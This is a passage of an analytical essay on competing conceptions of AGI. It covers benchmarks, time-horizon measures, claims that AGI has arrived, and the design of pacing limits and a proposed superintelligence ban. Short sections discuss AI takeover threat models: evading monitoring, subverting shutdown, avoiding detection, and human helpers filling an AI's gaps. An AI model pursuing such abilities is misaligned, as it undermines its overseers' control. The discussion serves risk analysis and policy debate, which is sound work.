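Chilson and Schwitzgebel predicted that even the most capable systems would sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Oran Kelly of Google DeepMind, Kementsietsidis and colleagues set out to measure such failures. They wrote elementary questions that at least one leading model got wrong. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

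The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Within a family, the task stays the same while details such as names or layout change. A family stayed in the exam only if at least three out of four people had solved its original question. To pass a family consistently, a model must answer each of the four questions correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Consistent, all families | Consistent, mathematics and procedures | Consistent, vision |
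|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

These five models averaged 97 percent on single tries and 86 percent for consistency. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times and calculated how often four of the six runs, picked at random, would all be correct. A few errors can lower this score a lot. If a model always answers three questions in a family correctly but gets the fourth wrong once in six runs, it is correct in 23 of 24 runs, or 96 percent. But only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four runs of the fourth question avoid the mistake, so its consistency on that family is 33 percent.

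The five models' errors are concentrated on particular questions, which they tend to get wrong repeatedly. This is why they pass 86 percent of families. If each answer had an independent 3 percent chance of being wrong, they would pass only about 60 percent. A model that fails one question in a family usually answers the other three correctly. A model that miscounts the mugs in one picture can therefore count mugs, but it is hard to predict which picture it will get wrong.

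Across the 18 models tested, about 73 percent of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting. An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second judge from another company put the figure at 72 percent. Extra reasoning helped little with vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency fell by 42 points in mathematics and procedures but by only 3 in vision.

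People and models also struggled with different kinds of question. Across 19 kinds, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models were weak at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. One would expect this of strange intelligence, but the way the questions were chosen probably exaggerates the difference. A logic puzzle has to be tricky to stump a leading model, and tricky puzzles are also harder for people.

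The exam also doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people. Individual people answered the original questions correctly 90.8 percent of the time, which is below all five models' scores on the whole exam. They answered each question only once, so their consistency wasn't measured. If errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would get four questions in a row right only 68 percent of the time. But people can probably catch many of their slips by looking again, while most of the models' visual errors remained after extra thinking.

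The weakness in vision is also shrinking. Consistency on visual questions rose from 74 to 90 percent between the releases of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### "I do think we're there"

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig said in 2023 that AGI had arrived. According to Musser, they said this because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a fuller case in *Nature* in February 2026. They are researchers in philosophy, linguistics and data science at the University of California, San Diego. Erika Johnson summarises their argument in an article for the university.

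Chen and his colleagues look for breadth (ability in several domains) and depth (strong performance within each). They argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability, because no individual person has all of these. They consider three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation. Another group at their university had found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. The middle tier includes gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They conclude that leading models have reached the lower two tiers, and that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

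It is fair to hold machines to the standard we apply to individual people, and doing so rules out demands that no person could meet. But we can judge a person from a conversation and a degree partly because human abilities tend to go together. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but could not remember what happened yesterday, which a graduate almost certainly can. Chen and his colleagues reduce this problem by looking at many domains, but they do not test everything we take for granted in people.

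They also answer the objection that language models have no bodies by pointing out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. His case shows that a general intelligence doesn't need to move, but he was already an adult when he fell ill, so it doesn't show that one could develop without a body.

Chen's group and Hendrycks's group both compare machines with people, but Chen's group found AGI only four months after Hendrycks's group reported a score of 57 percent. Newer models explain little of the difference. Chen's group can count a system as AGI if it is good at enough things, even if it lacks a particular ability, whereas Hendrycks's group requires all ten abilities.

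OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The next day the analyst Ben Thompson published an interview with the company's president, Greg Brockman, who spoke of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Thompson (2026), in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). According to 卜's report on the same interview, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*, Brockman also thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. Being vague about which model crossed it is reasonable if progress is gradual and AGI has no sharp boundary, but it also makes the claim very hard to refute.

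Huang followed with a post on X declaring that AGI had arrived (Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026)). It was his second such declaration that year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out his financial interest in the claim, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use. He could still be right, but that interest is a good reason to ask him for evidence.

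The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades and concluded that no test is generally accepted. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. For some older tests, including Turing's, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It also cautioned against crediting one system with another's achievements. According to OpenAI, its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from a stronger internal model, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify the proof.

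Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed one test, a list of ten tasks, and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus pointed to the list in his response to Huang. Some of the tasks now look within reach, such as mastering a new video game within hours or turning written proofs into a form that computers can check. But three of the others are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. A system that managed the other seven tasks would still need one of these to reach eight, and almost no human can do any of them. By the reasoning of Chen and his colleagues, the test therefore requires something well beyond ordinary general intelligence.

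### Almost AGI

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defines AGI more modestly in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November and judged it "almost" AGI, or what he calls "Jagged AGI".

In one trial he asked the model to turn a small keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked on the first try.

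In another trial, Mollick asked the model for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of his MBA students. He stopped the trial before the business opened, so it shows that the model can plan a business but not whether it can run one.

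Mollick also asked the model to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the finished website, which he thought would have taken people months to make. Of the earlier versions, the first was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes of his complaint, but it hadn't found any of them itself. Mollick wasn't sure whether to blame its taste or his own instructions.

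Mollick writes that the unevenness is no longer a matter of simple errors. That may be true of the long projects he tried, which were mostly text and code, but it isn't true of pictures. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 93 percent of questions correctly on a single try but passed only 62 percent of the visual families consistently.

Two researchers who promoted the idea of AGI long before companies adopted it told Musser that current systems fall short. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and learn better while reading much less than the whole internet. Like Chollet, he judges a system by how efficiently it learns, so no list of accomplishments could satisfy him. He also expects such a system to reason much better than people do.

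Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and said that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The missing spark would count against an AI that had to match the most creative people. But his other remark is close to a description of human-level AI. A machine that can do whatever an expert asks of it meets Mollick's definition for that expert's work, even if the expert could have done the same work more slowly.

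## What each conception leads people to expect of advanced AI (2010 to 2026)

The philosopher David Chalmers showed in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. He restates Good's argument and replaces intelligence with any capacity that meets two conditions. First, an increase in the capacity must bring at least a proportional increase in the ability to make systems that have it. Chalmers calls such a capacity self-amplifying, and skill at designing AI might be one. Second, other abilities that people care about must tend to rise with it, though they may rise more slowly. If both conditions hold and nothing interferes, all these abilities grow enormously as machines design their successors.

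Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 1.5 times as good at designing AI as it is. After ten generations, design ability is about 58 times its starting level. Skill in biology ends at about 6 times its starting level if it rises by 20 percent per generation, but it doesn't rise at all if it is independent of design ability.

Independence therefore violates the second condition but not the first. The machine would be superb at designing AI designers but no better at curing diseases. Chalmers counts this among the possible obstacles to his conclusion. But designing AI includes designing AI for biology, so a machine that knew little about proteins might still build a better AlphaFold if it had the data. Skill in biology would fail to rise only if that route were also blocked, as it might be where data are scarce or experiments are slow.

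The first condition can fail too, because AI research itself draws on several abilities. If writing and running code took 80 percent of researchers' time and became ten times as fast, while choosing what to try took as long as before, research would go only 3.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only five times as fast. "In proportion" also requires a scale on which it is meaningful to call one system 1.5 times as good at design as another. Chalmers needs such a scale for design ability, even though he does without a single scale for all abilities.

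### Three pictures of advanced AI

People who expect an intelligence explosion usually picture Burnham's deep world, in which most tasks depend on one ability that developers can scale up. They expect progress to speed up sharply once AI does AI research well. They most fear that a single system, or a single company's systems, will surpass everyone else at nearly everything at once, including deceiving overseers.

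Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued instead in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and computing power. One might translate, another design circuits and another test software. Services could also develop new services, so AI could speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. Drexler expected services eventually to do almost everything people want done, at a superhuman level.

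A person can therefore believe that intelligence consists of many separate abilities and still expect fast, dramatic progress. The danger is different, because no single machine would have goals of its own to pursue against its makers. People could still misuse the services, or assemble them into an agent that had such goals.

Drexler's picture only partly fits today's AI. One general model now does many jobs that he would have given to separate services. But companies usually run it as many separate sessions, each with its own task and permissions, which resembles his services more than it resembles Bostrom's single superintelligence.

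Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, proposed a third picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which depends little on how many abilities make up intelligence. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. They expect the whole process to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their factories to suit them, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people owe their power over the world mostly to technology rather than to better brains, so a more intelligent machine wouldn't automatically be more powerful. They regard a catastrophic loss of control over AI as speculative and worry more about accidents, misuse, inequality and concentrated power.

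Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that adoption was already much faster than this, partly because workers start using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. In November 2025, members of the two camps agreed in a joint article that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what AI will be able to do and when.

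Some recent evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the gap between test scores and useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. This result doesn't show how long the gap will last. The obstacles to adoption are weakest in AI research, since a company can start using its own model the day training ends.

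### One case: a model that improves sharply at AI research

In 2026, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discussed an unreleased Anthropic model that scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers. Two earlier models had scored 54.8 and 50.3 percent. Mowshowitz suggests that the new model could be highly specialised for internal tasks, which would make its score a poor guide to its performance on other tasks.

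Suppose that a model makes a much larger jump of this kind. The three pictures lead to different expectations about its other skills:

| Skill | One scalable ability | Many services | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Improves at once, without special training | Improves when developers build or train a system for it, which they can now do faster | Answers may improve quickly, but treatments still wait for trials |
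| Persuasion | Improves at once, perhaps beyond the best human persuaders | Improves if somebody trains for it | Stays close to trained people when the listener's own interests point the other way |
| Robotics | Planning improves at once, and control of the body follows | Depends mainly on data from robots | Takes many years to spread, because robots must be safe, reliable and cheap |

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly make the prediction in the entry on persuasion under normal technology. They argue that at some tasks a machine can't do much better than skilled humans, however capable it is.

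The first two columns differ most just after the jump, before anyone has trained the model for the other skills. Testers could then compare the model with its predecessor on all three. The robotics comparison would be the most informative, because robotics has the least in common with writing and testing code. A gain in biology would be harder to interpret, since a better pretrained model may simply know more about every science.

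The evidence so far fits neither column well. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. In November, METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks.

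One explanation is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best where a computer can check the results quickly. Gains might then spread between subjects but stop where results are hard to check. In the imagined case, the model would improve more at the calculations in biology than at choosing which experiment is worth a year's work. The model's gains would be broader than those of Drexler's separate services, but narrower than if one ability were behind everything.

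### Why claims about pace need equal units

The three pictures also differ on speed, and METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR's researchers timed human experts on a set of tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a curve to each model's results. It has the form

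chance of success = σ(*α* × (log *h* − log *t*))

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon, *α* sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and σ is the S-shaped function from Epoch AI's index.

In early 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 110 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 40 hours would grow to about 400 hours in a year, compared with about 130 hours at the older rate.

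These figures seem to show that AI is accelerating, but the conclusion depends on the units. Take four imaginary models, released at equal intervals, with horizons that double each time. The last column applies METR's formula with natural logarithms and an *α* of 1:

| Model | Time horizon | Doublings since the first model | Chance of finishing a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
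| Second | 2 hours | 1 | 67% |
| Third | 4 hours | 2 | 80% |
| Fourth | 8 hours | 3 | 89% |

Progress is accelerating when measured in hours, steady when measured in doublings, and slowing down when measured by success on a one-hour task. All three columns describe the same results and rank the models identically. Deciding which description of progress is right would require knowing which column increases by equal amounts whenever ability does.

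Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI is known to have equal steps, as degrees Celsius do. The step from 1 to 2 degrees is the same amount of warming as the step from 2 to 3. Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If ability grew in proportion to minutes, this one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the update is about 1.3, while the rise from one minute to 293 is 8.2.

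Lewis suggests that the exponential curve may reflect how people work. If the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, steady gains in models' ability will make their time horizons grow exponentially. That would make doublings the more natural unit, but Lewis accepts that the numbers alone aren't enough to choose between the two readings.

Epoch AI's index has the same problem, because its S-shaped curve determines how many points of capability a rise in score corresponds to. A straight line with its ends cut off fits the data about equally well and gives somewhat different gaps between models. Lewis also doubts that the index and the time horizon independently confirm a speed-up in 2024. Both began to rely more on long reasoning tasks around when reasoning models appeared, and tests that separate those models more sharply would make steady progress look faster. He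 calls this evidence far from conclusive.

Units are less of a problem when the claim is more specific. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 took 4.4 hours of active work to speed up a training program as much as people using Opus 4.6 did in eight. That is a 1.8-fold speed-up, measured in hours, which are equal units. But the result covers one task, so it doesn't show how much faster research as a whole became. Time horizons also vary by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software and found much shorter horizons for operating a computer by sight and slower improvement in self-driving. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad summary, because people already know why they care about wages or unemployment.

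### Tying policy to one number

A limit on AI development needs a measure that puts models in the right order, but not one with equal units, because regulators only have to know whether a model is above or below the limit. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki argues that perplexity should inform safety standards shared between companies. Companies would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

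The measure does show rapid progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, a year's progress used to raise the probability that a model assigned to the correct next piece of text by about 2 percent on average, and now raises it by about 17 percent. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the figures may not describe progress in other subjects equally well.

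Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). His first objection is that loss ignores the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit set between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

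Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss worse on purpose without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss subtler ones.

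Kaplan's third objection is that companies would do more reinforcement learning if it were the only way they could improve their models, and he thinks it carries a greater risk of producing models that behave in unintended ways. Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods while the limit was in force, and could advance very quickly if the limit ended. They still support the proposal because even an incomplete limit would gain time and could be amended.

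Laws have used a different number, the amount of computation used to train a model. California's SB 53, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that found a more efficient training method could build a stronger model and stay below that threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were relying on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to other methods, such as longer reasoning.

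Kaplan would keep loss and add three measurements: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Measuring overall capability still requires choosing tests and deciding how to weight them. The other two measurements concern specific abilities, and a regulator could act on either without deciding how intelligent the model is.

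### The traits in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that defines superintelligence in two ways. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the term covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

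The first definition is far less demanding than Bostrom's, which requires a system to greatly exceed people. It is close to the usual definition of AGI and just as vague about which people and which tasks count. A judge who accepted Chen and his colleagues' argument that current language models already have general intelligence might conclude that the bill bans them.

The bill also bans any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Sanders's office also named the ability to subvert shutdown commands, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global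 Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*.

A rule that any one trait is enough avoids the problem of weighting abilities, because strength in one can't offset weakness in another. It also doesn't depend on whether general intelligence exists. But each trait needs its own threshold, and the bill's thresholds are vague. Reason objects that the sponsors themselves say today's models can automate research and hack, so by their own account the bill would outlaw existing AI. Supporters of a pause may want that, but it makes the list a poor way to distinguish future dangers from present products.

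"Greatly accelerate" is also hard to measure. According to Reason, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If more than half of the extra speed came from AI, then AI made progress about 1.3 to 2 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as "greatly". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

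### How general a dangerous system has to be

Some serious dangers require only one strong ability. AI companies already test for these dangers one at a time, much as Pinker would have engineers deal with the hazards of a technology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in success between the two groups shows how much the model helps. A model could help novices substantially in such a test and still be unable to count the mugs in a picture.

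An AI that took power from people would need more abilities, including long-term planning, hacking, persuasion and avoiding detection, but it would not need most human abilities. Bostrom's list of the six skills that matter most for a takeover doesn't include physical dexterity. He thought one of the six, improving AI, could bring the others, which is Chalmers's second condition. If abilities are independent, a system would have to acquire the other five separately.

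An AI's lack of an ability protects people only if nobody else supplies it. Suppose a harmful project has four stages, and an AI has a 90 percent chance of managing each of three and a 10 percent chance of managing the fourth. Working alone, it would succeed about 7 percent of the time. With help from a person who has a 70 percent chance of managing the fourth stage, it would succeed 51 percent of the time. Drexler's AI services could fill each other's gaps in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the project also needs money, equipment and access, which people can withhold from an AI however capable it is.

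How much a gap matters also depends on the danger. GPT-5's inability to store new memories would have seriously hindered a plan that took months, but would hardly have mattered to someone who wanted help writing malicious software in an afternoon.
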